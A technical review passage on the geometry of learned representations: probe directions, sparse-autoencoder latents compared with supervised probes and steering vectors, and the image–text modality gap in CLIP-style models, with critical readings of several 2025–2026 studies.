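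Graf and colleagues prove the matching result for logistic weights. Under the conditions described earlier, when an ideal encoder and a linear classifier minimise cross-entropy together, each class's weight vector is a positive multiple of that class's corner. By symmetry, a softmax probe fitted afterwards to frozen, collapsed classes has weights in the same directions. Swapping any two of the other classes leaves the problem unchanged, and a penalty on the weights makes the solution unique, so the weights for class $k$ must point along $v_k$.

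### Where the directions part

Real classes keep some internal variation, and it is rarely the same in every direction. For example, two classes in two dimensions might have means that differ by $(2,\,0.4)$, with uncorrelated coordinates whose variances within each class are 4 and 0.01. The means are farther apart along the first coordinate, but they differ by only one within-class standard deviation there, compared with four along the second.

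| | Difference of means | Fisher's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | (2, 0.4) | (0.5, 40) |
| Gap between projected means | 4.16 | 17 |
| Standard deviation of projection | 4.00 | 4.12 |
| Separation | 1.04 | 4.12 |
| Accuracy if both classes are Gaussian | 70% | 98% |

The two vectors are 78 degrees apart. The difference of means points almost entirely along the coordinate with the larger gap, even though that coordinate is noisy. Someone who judged this representation only by the difference of means would conclude that the concept was barely present.

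A logistic probe's direction can fall anywhere between the difference of means and Fisher's direction. If the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the log-odds of the concept are a linear function of $h$ with slope $S^{-1}\Delta$, so a probe with plenty of data and a light penalty approaches Fisher's direction. A heavy penalty keeps the weights near zero, where the gradient of the loss is $-\Delta/4$ if the classes are the same size, so the weights turn toward the difference of means. Two teams can therefore report quite different vectors as "the probe direction" for the same concept because they used different penalties.

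Fisher's direction isn't always the better choice in practice. A few hundred examples are too few to estimate $S$ in thousands of dimensions without some correction, while the two means are fairly easy to estimate. When $S\Delta$ is a multiple of $\Delta$, the two directions coincide, so the difference of means works just as well. Contrastive training may also help the difference of means, even when it doesn't collapse the classes. The difference of means suffers from spread along the line joining two class centres, and this spread shrank sharply in the experiments of Luthra, Yang and Galanti.

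### What a single latent has to do

The decoder vector has a looser connection to the others. Averaging an SAE's reconstructions over each class and subtracting gives

$$\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_0=\sum_q\big(\bar z_q^{\,1}-\bar z_q^{\,0}\big)\,d_q,$$

where $\bar z_q^{\,1}$ and $\bar z_q^{\,0}$ are the average values of latent $q$ with and without the concept. If only one latent changes between the classes, its decoder vector is parallel to the difference of the reconstructed means. If ten latents change, as was typical in the experiments of Mueller and colleagues, each decoder vector supplies only part of that difference.

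Choosing the latent is a separate problem. Zehavi and colleagues score selectivity by dividing a latent's mean activation on the target by its mean activation on the background, so a latent that rarely fires can still score well. For example, a latent that has the value 10 on 5% of the target's tokens and 0 on the rest has a target mean of 0.5. If its background mean is 0.02, it scores 25 even though it misses 95% of the target's tokens.

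Suppose the latent also has the value 10 whenever it fires on the background, so it must fire on 0.2% of background tokens. Then its AUC is only 0.52. AUC is the chance that a random target token gets a higher value than a random background token, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Another latent with the value 1 on every target token and 0.2 on every background token would score only 5, but a threshold of 0.5 would separate the two groups perfectly.

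The first latent is a decent detector of target passages, though a poor detector of target tokens. If it fires independently on each token, it will fire at least once in over 99% of 100-token target passages and in 18% of background passages of that length. A selectivity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the task is to classify tokens or passages.

### Do SAE latents match supervised directions?

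Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes didn't help in the standard setting described earlier. They also tested the probes in conditions where a dictionary of ready-made concepts ought to help. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes had no meaningful advantage on average in any of these conditions.

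They also tested the probes on altered data. A single latent could detect whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 after they translated the sentences into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English and not at all to the French. Nobody could have told from the original data whether the latent represented living rooms or an English phrase.

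Other latents relied on shortcuts. One separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, apparently by activating on punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop. An ordinary logistic probe learned the same shortcut, so the problem was in the dataset.

SAEs did better in one case. The predictions from a single latent for ungrammatical text differed from many of the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On the apparently mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than a logistic probe trained on the same faulty labels. A classifier built on one latent has very few parameters to fit, so it was probably less likely to fit the errors. But the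 logistic probe had also identified many of the bad labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why an earlier result from Anthropic had slightly favoured SAE probes. Their SAE probes read only the last token of a text and beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole text raised this to 19.6%. When they gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens too, the figure dropped to 8.7%. Much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing a probe that read the whole text with one that didn't.

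Newer SAE designs didn't clearly close the gap. Across eight architectures published between October 2023 and December 2024, probing performance rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Steering, and latents with a sign

The AxBench benchmark (Wu et al., 2025) compares directions on both detection and steering. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, say its results show that a direction's success at detection doesn't necessarily predict its success at steering. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, cite it as evidence that the simple difference of means can steer better than SAEs.

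Zhu and colleagues attribute part of this to the non-negativity of SAE latents. Many concepts have two poles, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. One difference-of-means vector covers both, since adding it moves an activation toward one pole and subtracting it moves the activation toward the other. A non-negative latent can move an activation in only one direction along its decoder vector, so an ordinary SAE needs a separate latent for each pole.

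Their remedy, AbsTopK, changes one step of the encoder. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries, while AbsTopK keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. With entries (3, −5, 1, −0.5) and $k=2$, TopK keeps 3 and 1, and AbsTopK keeps 3 and −5. In one example, a single AbsTopK latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

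They then steered two language models toward safer behaviour. The table gives the models' scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests where a higher score means safer behaviour, and on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Without steering, Qwen3-4B scores 17.0 on HarmBench and 77.3 on MMLU, and Gemma-2-2B scores 19.0 and 52.2.

| Model and layer | HarmBench: TopK | AbsTopK | Difference of means | MMLU: TopK | AbsTopK | Difference of means |
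|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 18 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen, 20 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemma, 12 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| Gemma, 16 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

AbsTopK beat TopK in every comparison, most clearly in how much general knowledge the model retained. It beat the difference of means on safety in one row out of four, and on MMLU in three, with one tie. AbsTopK and the difference of means never differ by more than one point, and the table has no error bars, so it shows at most that the two methods are about equal.

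Even in that comparison, Zhu and colleagues steered in two different ways. They added a multiple of the mean difference to the activations, but with the SAE they fixed one latent at a constant value. Stronger steering usually increases safety and reduces knowledge, so the result depends on how strongly they steered in each case. They also don't explain how they picked the latent out of roughly 37,000 in the Gemma SAE. If they used labelled prompts, the SAE needed supervision too, and picking the best of many latents makes it look better than it is (a later section deals with this).

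The AbsTopK results don't overturn the probing results, because the studies differ in too many ways. Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection, comparing SAEs with non-negative latents to five kinds of tuned classifier. Zhu and colleagues used a different SAE and compared it with only one supervised method, the difference of means, and only on steering. In their detection tests, they compared AbsTopK with other SAEs. It usually did better, but on sparse probing it did worse than an ordinary SAE in two of eight combinations of model and layer.

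Signed latents would also have a drawback for contrastive SAEs, because a contrastive loss would no longer give each concept its own latents. Separated codes have to use separate latents only because the codes contain no negative entries.

### Why detecting and steering can need different directions

A detector depends on the activations that a model produces. Steering depends on what the model's later layers do with them. Let $f(h)$ be some behaviour, such as the log-probability of the word "she", as a function of the activation $h$. Adding a small step $\alpha v$ changes it by about

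$$f(h+\alpha v)-f(h)\approx\alpha\,v\cdot\nabla f(h),$$

so for a step of fixed length the most effective direction is the gradient $\nabla f$. The best detector is $S^{-1}\Delta$. The gradient comes from the weights of the later layers and $S^{-1}\Delta$ from the statistics of the data, and nothing forces them to line up.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the later layers depend only on the first, noisy coordinate, so that the gradient is (1, 0). A step of length 1 along the difference of means then changes the behaviour by 0.98. The same step along Fisher's direction changes it by only 0.01, so Fisher's direction is nearly useless for steering even though it is an excellent detector. If the later layers depend only on the second coordinate instead, the step along Fisher's direction changes the behaviour by almost exactly 1, and the step along the difference of means changes it by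 0.20. A researcher who looks only at activations can't tell which case applies.

SAEs allow for this difference to some extent, because they read with one vector and write with another. Suppose two latents have decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). To recover the first latent without interference from the second, the encoder has to read along a vector orthogonal to (0.6, 0.8), such as (1, −0.75). Reading along the first latent's decoder vector would pick up both latents. But the decoder vector is still fitted to reconstruct activations, and some of what it reconstructs may have no effect on later layers.

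### Learning a direction from contrasts

Drechsel and Herbold tested whether the source of a direction matters, using pairs of words that differ in one respect. For a sentence whose next word is "she", they take "he" as the alternative. They extract a vector $\phi$ for each word, subtract, and average over $N$ examples:

$$d=\frac1N\sum_i o_i\big[\phi(x_i,y_i^{F})-\phi(x_i,y_i^{A})\big].$$

Here $x_i$ is the context, $y_i^F$ is the actual word, $y_i^A$ is the alternative, and the sign $o_i=\pm1$ makes all the differences point toward the same pole. If $\phi$ is the activation after the model has read the word, $d$ is a difference of means. $\phi$ could also be the gradient of the prediction loss for that word, taken with respect to either the activation or the model's weights.

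They compared these sources on 15 tasks, including gender, emotion, language and grammatical number, in ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. The detection score was the worst of several measures, so a "French" direction had to distinguish French from German as well as from neutral text. The intervention score was the average change in the probability of the target word when they pushed the model toward the concept and away from it. They allowed only pushes that kept a measure of general language modelling above 99% of its original value.

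Drechsel and Herbold found that activations gave the best detectors and gradients gave the best interventions. Averaged weight gradients were the most effective for intervention overall, but using them requires editing the model's weights. Averaged activation gradients, which researchers can add to an activation like any other steering vector, were about twice as effective as the ordinary difference of means. Most of that advantage disappeared when they used all layers at once instead of selecting one.

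They also replaced the average with a small learned encoder and decoder that had a single latent. This consistently made detection worse and didn't consistently improve intervention. A hybrid that detected with activations and intervened with weight gradients generally improved on the other learned versions, but didn't consistently beat the simple averages.

Pretrained SAEs detected concepts less well than the difference of means, and their interventions had the smallest effect of any method, changing the target's probability by 0.05 on average. The comparison used one latent per concept, which is how people tend to use SAEs but puts them at a disadvantage if concepts are usually spread over several latents.

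The test somewhat favored the gradients. The intervention score measures the probability of a particular next word, and the gradient of the loss on that word is by definition the direction that changes this probability fastest. A test on longer passages might give a different ranking, but Drechsel and Herbold didn't run one.

Token position also matters. Before the model reads "he" or "she", the activations for the two versions of a sentence are identical, so a difference of means has to be taken at the word itself. The intervention has to act earlier, while the model is predicting the word, and gradients are available there. When Drechsel and Herbold chose SAE latents from this earlier position, the average change rose from 0.05 to 0.075. SAEs were still far behind, so position seems to explain only part of the gap. The same check is impossible for the difference of means, which would be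 zero at the earlier position.

### Concepts that change a behaviour

In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues look for the concepts behind a model's behaviour without using concept labels. In their running example, a language model reads a short biography and answers whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The answer is yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants it depends on gender. The model's answers therefore fall into four groups, and two concepts, occupation and gender, explain them.

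Their method adds a narrow layer $\tau$ on top of the model, with one output per concept, and trains it with two losses. One asks a linear classifier to predict the behaviour group from the outputs. The other says that moving between groups $k$ and $l$ should require changing only one output:

$$\min_{i,j}\big\|\tau(x_{l,j})-\tau(x_{k,i})-\delta_{kl}\big\|^2.$$

The shift $\delta_{kl}$ has a single nonzero entry, and together the shifts for different pairs of groups must use every output. Because of the minimum, only the best-matching pair of examples needs to fit. This method is contrastive in that it compares groups, but unlike InfoNCE it has no softmax and does not push negatives apart.

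Goyal and colleagues prove that the classifier alone recovers the concepts up to an affine map, so the outputs could still mix gender with occupation. If changing a single concept is enough to move between groups, adding the second loss recovers each concept up to order and scale. The reason is similar to the one for non-negative codes. Rotating the outputs by 45 degrees would make a change in gender alter both of them, but the shift can have only one nonzero entry.

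The test used real biographies with simulated behaviour, so the true concepts were known. In the table, informativeness measures how well all the outputs together predict the concepts, and disentanglement measures whether each output depends on only one concept. The activations come from Llama-3.1-8B. The SAE rows show results for the layer with the highest disentanglement.

| Representation | Informativeness | Disentanglement |
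|---|---|---|
| Narrow layer without the one-output rule | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| Narrow layer with the one-output rule | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| SAE, all 32,000 latents | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| SAE, two latents that best predict the behaviour | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| SAE, best latent for each concept | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The SAE's code as a whole contained the information, but no pair of latents did. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the SAE was trained without the behaviour labels, and Goyal and colleagues simulated the behaviour with a rule that satisfies their own assumption. The gap between the first two rows is better evidence, because both versions were trained on the same labels.

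They also applied the method to a more realistic case, refusals by the same Llama model. Harmful, harmless and merely harmful-sounding prompts lined up along two axes, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic. They judged this from a plot, with no known answer to compare it with. Despite the title, they didn't change any activations to see whether the model's behaviour changed accordingly, and they leave steering to future work. The causal interpretation depends on the assumption about single concepts, which they admit is hard to verify.

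### Does separation improve reconstruction?

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, claim that increasing the separation between clusters of SAE codes improves reconstruction. If that were right, adding a contrastive term would not make reconstruction worse.

They took pretrained SAEs for three small language models and collected the codes for the names of months, weekdays and chemical elements. They grouped the codes into clusters, moved each cluster as a block, using five step sizes, and decoded the moved codes. With larger steps, the clusters were further apart and the reconstruction error was lower. For months in Pythia-70M, the average distance between cluster centres rose from 8.2 to 13.7, and the error fell from 471 to 248. The correlation between distance and error ranged from −0.89 to −0.97 across the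 models.

The experiment can't support the causal claim, because the procedure selected for low error. The loss that guided the moves was

$$L=d_{\text{GW}}+\text{MSE},$$

where $d_{\text{GW}}$ measures how much the overall shape of the codes has changed and MSE is the reconstruction error. According to the pseudocode, the program tries ten positions, takes a random step between them, and keeps the position with the lowest loss. A fall in the error is therefore what the search was looking for.

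Random steps also push clusters apart on their own. If two centres $c_i$ and $c_j$ take independent steps $\alpha r_i$ and $\alpha r_j$ with mean zero and average squared length $\rho^2$, then

$$\mathbb E\big\|(c_i+\alpha r_i)-(c_j+\alpha r_j)\big\|^2=\|c_i-c_j\|^2+2\alpha^2\rho^2.$$

Larger steps increase the distance whether or not distance has anything to do with reconstruction. They also let the search look further afield for a low error. The step size could produce the whole correlation by itself. (The main text describes the steps as stochastic gradients of the loss. In that case the error would be steering the clusters directly, which is no better for the claim.)

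As a check, Sun and colleagues ran a second version that replaced $d_{\text{GW}}$ with a term that rewards distance. This term was negligible compared with the error, and the same correlation appeared. They conclude that separation causes the improvement. But if the distance term was negligible, the search was effectively minimising the error alone, and the clusters moved apart as a by-product. This result fits lower error causing separation at least as well as separation causing lower error.

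A proper test would move clusters apart or together by fixed amounts, chosen without using the reconstruction error, and then measure that error. The moved codes would also have to stay sparse and non-negative, because otherwise the SAE could not produce them.

The contrastive SAEs in the previous section come closer to such a test, because their designers changed the training objective and measured reconstruction separately. Reconstruction barely changed for text and got much worse for video. Training had to balance the two losses, so these results don't isolate the effect of separation either, but they give no sign that separating codes makes activations easier to reconstruct.

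## Why do image and text representations stay apart after contrastive training?

CLIP's training pulls every image toward its own caption, but images and captions still occupy different regions of the sphere, and a linear classifier can distinguish them almost perfectly. *Mind the Gap* (Liang et al., 2022) described this separation, which researchers have since called the modality gap (a modality is a type of input, such as images or text).

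Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, measured the gap in six models. For a small version of CLIP, the average image and the average caption were 0.72 apart, out of a maximum of 2, on pairs collected from the web. Yet the model ranked an example's correct partner first among 256 candidates 97% of the time. For SigLIP, which replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, the distance was 0.97 and the success rate was 96%.

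### How retrieval works across a gap

Four points are enough to show how a model can match pairs well while keeping the modalities apart.

| | Gap axis | Dog axis | Car axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Car photo | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Dog caption | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Car caption | −0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

Each photo has cosine similarity 0.28 with its own caption and −0.36 with the wrong one. Each caption is therefore closer to its own photo than to the other, and retrieval is perfect. But the two photos have cosine similarity 0.36 with each other, so the dog photo is closer to the car photo than to its own caption.

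The softmax barely penalises this arrangement. Let photo $i$ be $(a, b\,e_i)$ and caption $j$ be $(-a, b\,e_j)$, where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are unit vectors for the content and $a^2+b^2=1$. Their similarity is

$$-a^2+b^2\,(e_i\cdot e_j).$$

The term $-a^2$ is the same for every caption, so its contribution cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax. The gap raises the loss only by making $b$ smaller, which shrinks the differences between the scores of right and wrong captions. At τ=0.1, the loss in the example is 0.0017 with the gap and 0.00005 without it. At τ=0.01, where CLIP's learned temperature ends up, both losses are below $10^{-27}$.

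### Initialisation, temperature and mismatched pairs

Liang and colleagues attributed the initial gap to a "cone effect", in which an untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. ReLU layers can cause this because their outputs are non-negative, and non-negative vectors can't point in opposite directions, so each layer makes unrelated inputs more alike. In very wide layers with random weights, two inputs with a cosine similarity of 0 reach 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. CLIP's encoders are more complicated, but two encoders with different random weights will generally start with different cones.

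In the example, the gradient has no component that directly closes the gap between the cones. The pull and the push have equal total weight, and every caption has the same value on the gap axis, so they cancel exactly along it. The gap can still shrink indirectly, because the vectors have unit length and a longer content part makes the gap coordinate smaller. But this effect is proportional to $(1-\pi_p)/\tau$, where $\pi_p$ is the probability of the right caption. This factor is 0.35 at τ=1, 0.017 at τ=0.1 and practically zero at τ=0.01. A low temperature can therefore preserve a gap that initialisation created. Real batches contain harder negatives than the car in this example, so the effect doesn't disappear this completely in practice.

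Another possible cause is that an image and its caption contain different information. The caption "A dog on the grass" fits thousands of photographs and doesn't specify the breed, the light or the framing. If the image encoder records those details, part of its output has no counterpart in the caption. Some captions collected from the web are also wrong.

Yi, Douady and Chen found in a 2025 analysis, cited by Cai and colleagues, that the contrastive loss is lowest with no gap if nothing restricts where the points can go. If images and captions collapse into different hyperplanes, a gap remains and equals the smallest angle between those hyperplanes.

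### A term that rewards separation

Cai and colleagues propose that the objective itself is a cause of the separation. With one modality, their theory gives a single spread-out equilibrium, as an earlier section explained. With two, the result changes because the negatives for an image are captions, and vice versa.

Let $\rho_1$ be the density of images on the sphere and $\rho_2$ the density of captions. For an image at position $z$, the softmax denominator adds up the captions near $z$. With unlimited negatives and a sharp enough kernel, it is proportional to $\rho_2(z)$. Up to a constant, the image-to-caption loss is then

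$$\frac1\tau\int U_1(z)\,\rho_1(z)\,dz+\int\rho_1(z)\log\rho_2(z)\,dz,$$

where $U_1(z)$ is minus the average similarity between an image at $z$ and its caption. The last integral can be split:

$$\int\rho_1\log\rho_2=-H(\rho_1)-D(\rho_1\|\rho_2).$$

Here $H$ is again the entropy and $D$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence. CLIP averages this loss with the caption-to-image loss, which gives

$$\tfrac12\big[F_1(\rho_1)+F_2(\rho_2)\big]-\tfrac12\big[D(\rho_1\|\rho_2)+D(\rho_2\|\rho_1)\big],$$

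where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the single-modality energies from before. The divergences have a minus sign, so, other things being equal, the loss is lower when images and captions have different distributions.

With the captions held in place, the effective cost of putting an image at $z$ is

$$V(z)=\frac{U_1(z)}{\tau}+\log\rho_2(z).$$

Images are therefore penalized for being in regions where captions are dense, and doubling the caption density adds 0.69 to the penalty. The loss is also concave in $\rho_1$, so the images concentrate where $V$ is lowest instead of spreading out as they would in a Gibbs distribution, and the theory requires a minimum density everywhere to keep the divergence finite.

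Cai and colleagues' theory identifies a pressure toward separation but doesn't show that it is strong enough to keep images and captions apart. At τ=0.01, raising a pair's similarity by 0.007 offsets a doubling of caption density. The theory also holds $U_1$ fixed while the images move, although moving an image away from its caption normally makes the pair less similar. Cai and colleagues accept that the two distributions can coincide if the pairs are compatible enough. Their analysis describes the objective, not the path that training takes.

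### Testing the explanation

Cai and colleagues generated synthetic pairs from a shared angle. One modality was the angle as a point on a circle, and the other was the same angle after a random shift. They trained a linear encoder for each modality with the CLIP loss at τ=0.07, using eight sizes of shift and 20 runs per size. With no shift, the two encoders' outputs had nearly the same distribution. The distributions diverged more as the shifts got larger.

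The design allows a simpler explanation, which is that the outputs differed because the inputs did. The angles came from two clusters, each with a standard deviation of about 0.4 radians, and the largest shifts widened the clusters in the second modality to about 0.8. The outputs would have had different distributions even if both encoders had just copied their inputs.

They also measured nine pretrained models on 5,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a dataset in which each picture has several captions. Four of the nine show how loosely retrieval and the gap are related:

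| Model | Right caption ranked first | Right image ranked first | Distance between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-Core-L-14-336 | 74.1% | 55.9% | 0.85 |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 67.0% | 50.6% | 0.60 |
| ViT-B-16 | 49.2% | 30.2% | 0.87 |
| ResNet-50 | 48.0% | 28.9% | 0.85 |

The best and worst models at retrieval have the same gap between image and text representations. These models differ in size, data and training, so we can infer little about causes from comparing them.

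Cai and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models with some or all of the captions replaced by captions of other pictures that contained an object of the same category. They trained only the final projections and the temperature. Replacing every caption lowered the ResNet-50's average retrieval score from 39.8% to 22.6% and widened its gap from 0.85 to 1.08. For ViT-B-16, retrieval fell from 48.4% to 29.7% and the gap grew from 0.85 to 1.15. Replacing only a quarter of the captions already widened the gap sharply, while retrieval fell only a little.

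So mismatched pairs widen the gap, at least during fine-tuning. Both the mismatch account and the divergence account predict this, so the result supports them equally. Fine-tuning with the correct captions barely changed the ResNet-50's gap (from 0.849 to 0.845), which fits the argument that a low temperature leaves little force to close it. The accounts are compatible, and no experiment here measures how much each contributes.

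### One concept, two directions

If the gap were only a constant offset, it would do little harm to features. In the four-point example, the dog axis is the same for photos and captions, and subtracting each modality's average would remove the gap. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) asked whether individual concepts also have different directions in images and text.

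They write a matched image and caption as

$$x=\sum_i z_i\phi_i,\qquad y=\sum_i z_i\psi_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, and $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ are its directions in images and in text. They prove that if matched pairs have an average cosine below 1, then $\phi_i\neq\psi_i$ for at least one concept. This is a weak result, because in this model a constant offset counts as a concept with two directions. The measurements matter more.

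Lee and colleagues trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on caption embeddings for each of four models. They treated an image latent and a text latent as representing the same concept if the two tended to be active on the same image-caption pairs. Even when the correlation between their activations was above 0.8, the latents' decoder vectors usually pointed in clearly different directions. In one example, both latents responded to baseball and their activations had a correlation of 0.67, but their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. Larger versions of the four models gave similar results.

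Some of that angle could come from the SAEs, because two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts also learn somewhat different directions. Lee and colleagues don't report how large the angle would be in that case.

### When an SAE splits or merges a concept

Lee and colleagues analyse a simplified SAE that encodes both modalities, with only one latent active at a time and weights shared between the encoder and decoder. If concepts are rare enough, an input that contains any concept nearly always contains just one, so the SAE has to reconstruct single directions. With $n$ concepts, there are $2n$ such directions.

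If the SAE has at least $2n$ latents, it minimises the reconstruction error by giving each direction its own latent. "Dog" then has one latent for photos and another for captions, which researchers call a modality split. With fewer latents, some directions must share one. The best shared vector for two equally strong directions lies halfway between them, and using it adds $1-\rho$ to the total squared error, where $\rho$ is their cosine. Which directions merge therefore depends on their angle and strength, not their meaning. Suppose the image and text directions for "dog" have cosine 0.5, while the image directions for "dog" and "wolf" have cosine 0.8. Merging dog photos with dog captions then adds 0.5 to the error, but merging dog photos with wolf photos adds only 0.2.

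An extra loss can force the right merger. One option is to subtract $\lambda$ times the dot product of the two codes in a matched pair. For a single concept, separate latents cost nothing and earn no reward, while a shared latent costs

$$(1-\rho)-\lambda\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

Sharing gives a lower total loss once $\lambda>2(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. At $\rho=0.5$ the threshold is 0.67, and above it the codes align better but reconstruction is worse, because the SAE loses a quarter of each direction's squared length.

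In a synthetic test with known directions, a shared SAE was more accurate than two separate ones when the image and text directions coincided. When the directions were close but different, the shared SAE often merged them and reconstructed them less well. The theorem doesn't predict this merging, because the SAE had 8,192 latents for about 3,000 directions. Lee and colleagues note that dead latents reduce the number an SAE can use, which may explain the merging.

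Their alternative is to train separate SAEs, then renumber the text latents to match the image latents one-to-one, choosing the matching with the highest overall correlation. Renumbering doesn't change any latent's direction. They tested this method on CLIP by comparing SAE codes with each other. The group-sparse loss in the table also encourages shared latents, and the next part covers the equal-energy loss.

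| Method | Reconstruction error | Right caption first | Right image first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared, equal-energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate, then matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

Matching more than doubled the retrieval scores of the best shared SAE without worsening reconstruction, but 16.0% is still poor. Using the dense embeddings of ViT-B-16, a similar but not identical model, Cai and colleagues retrieved the right caption 49.2% of the time.

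The advantage also shrank with a larger model. On OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, matched SAEs found the right caption 27.4% of the time, compared with 26.5% for an ordinary shared SAE, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On ImageNet, the matched SAEs did worse, scoring 42.4% against the shared SAE's 50.9%. Larger models may represent concepts more similarly in the two modalities, or one-to-one matching may suit them less well.

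### Assuming equal energy

Dhimoïla and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that shared concepts ought to have shared latents. Their criterion is that such a latent has the same energy, meaning the same average squared activation, on images as on captions:

$$\mathbb E_{\text{images}}\big[z_k^2\big]=\mathbb E_{\text{captions}}\big[z_k^2\big].$$

Equal energy is necessary but not sufficient for their idea of a shared concept. A latent that responded to dogs in photos and cars in captions could still have equal energy in both. The loss they use is stricter because it is lower when the codes of each matched pair have a high cosine similarity.

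This loss pulls matched codes together but doesn't push mismatched codes apart, so latents that are active on every input can lower it by making matched codes similar without encoding their content. Such latents appeared when Dhimoïla and colleagues raised the loss's weight above 0.001. Below 0.0001, the loss had almost no effect. The researchers settled on weights near 0.0001, where reconstruction error still keeps the codes informative.

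On synthetic data in which shared concepts had identical directions, the extra loss raised the average match between learned and true activation patterns from 0.29 to 0.52. When the directions differed, the match barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.81, so the loss didn't create spurious shared concepts.

They then trained SAEs on a million image–caption pairs for each of six models. With the ordinary SAE on CLIP, latents active in both modalities contributed a third as much to the similarity of matched pairs as single-modality latents did. With the extra loss, they contributed 4.2 times as much, while the variance explained fell only from 86% to 84%. In the other five models, the extra loss raised this ratio by a factor of 1.6 to 4.

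Most latents in the new SAEs were active in both modalities. A few single-modality latents had very high energy and behaved like constant offsets. Other single-modality latents were more specific. One responded to badly cropped pictures, and another to captions that list famous names.

### Removing the single-modality latents

To test how these latents affect the gap, Dhimoïla and colleagues set them to zero, decoded the rest, and measured the gap and retrieval again. Both columns of the table use SAE reconstructions, so the comparison isolates the effect of removing the latents.

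| Model | Distance between averages, before → after | Right partner first, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.72 → 0.04 | 88.2% → 76.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.71 → 0.05 | 90.9% → 89.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.63 → 0.07 | 96.4% → 96.4% |
| SigLIP | 0.97 → 0.03 | 90.7% → 90.1% |

The distance between the averages almost disappears. The larger models lose little or nothing in retrieval, but the smallest CLIP loses 12 points, so the paper's summary that the removal doesn't harm performance is too strong. Before the removal, the SAE had already lowered that model's score by 9 points from the 97% its original embeddings achieved.

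Subtracting each modality's average (centring) is a much simpler way to bring the averages together, and it raised the small CLIP's score from 88.2% to 89.8%. But it left the two clouds of points with different shapes. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one cloud must move to reproduce the other, stayed at 0.69 after centring and fell to 0.36 after the removal. On MS-COCO, which the SAEs were not trained on, the removal also left a smaller distance between the averages than centring did (0.15 against 0.35). So the gap is more than a constant offset, and some of what the removal takes out varies from input to input.

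The split between latents is also useful for editing. In a test on clothing, the model receives a photo and a description of a change, such as "is not red but blue", and has to find a picture of the result. With SigLIP2, a simple classifier could tell the sum of the photo and description embeddings from a real image embedding 99% of the time. Using only the description's shared latents reduced this to 61%, where chance is 50%, and slightly improved retrieval, from 78.7% to 79.8%.

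### Matching pairs without a shared latent

The equal-energy loss seems to work in these experiments, but it gave no improvement in the tests by Lee and colleagues. They used a different kind of SAE and different training data, which may explain some of the disagreement. The retrieval measures also differed, since Dhimoïla and colleagues compared reconstructed embeddings and Lee and colleagues compared codes.

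Ignoring offsets, the dot product of two reconstructions is

$$\hat x\cdot\hat y=\sum_q\sum_r z_q(x)\,z_r(y)\,d_q\cdot d_r,$$

while the dot product of two codes includes only the terms with $q=r$ and leaves out the decoder vectors. If a baseball photo activates one latent at strength 1, and its caption activates another whose decoder vector has cosine 0.58 with the first, the pair contributes 0.58 to the similarity of the reconstructions and nothing to the similarity of the codes. An embedding can therefore match pairs well even if no concept has a latent that works for both modalities. (Sparse CLIP avoids this by applying the contrastive loss to the coordinates themselves.)

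High retrieval accuracy is evidence that a model can tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, but it is weak evidence that a given latent responds to the same concept in both images and text. Someone who picks a "baseball" latent by reading captions may find that it stays at zero on photographs of baseball, even though the model matches those photographs to the right captions.

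## How can one test whether the geometry is general?

Most of the results so far come from one dataset and a few small models, so they could fail on other data or models, as the "baseball" latent does on photographs. No single experiment can show whether a result is general, because it can generalize in one respect but not another.

| Claim: the geometry holds for | What the test changes | What would count against the claim |
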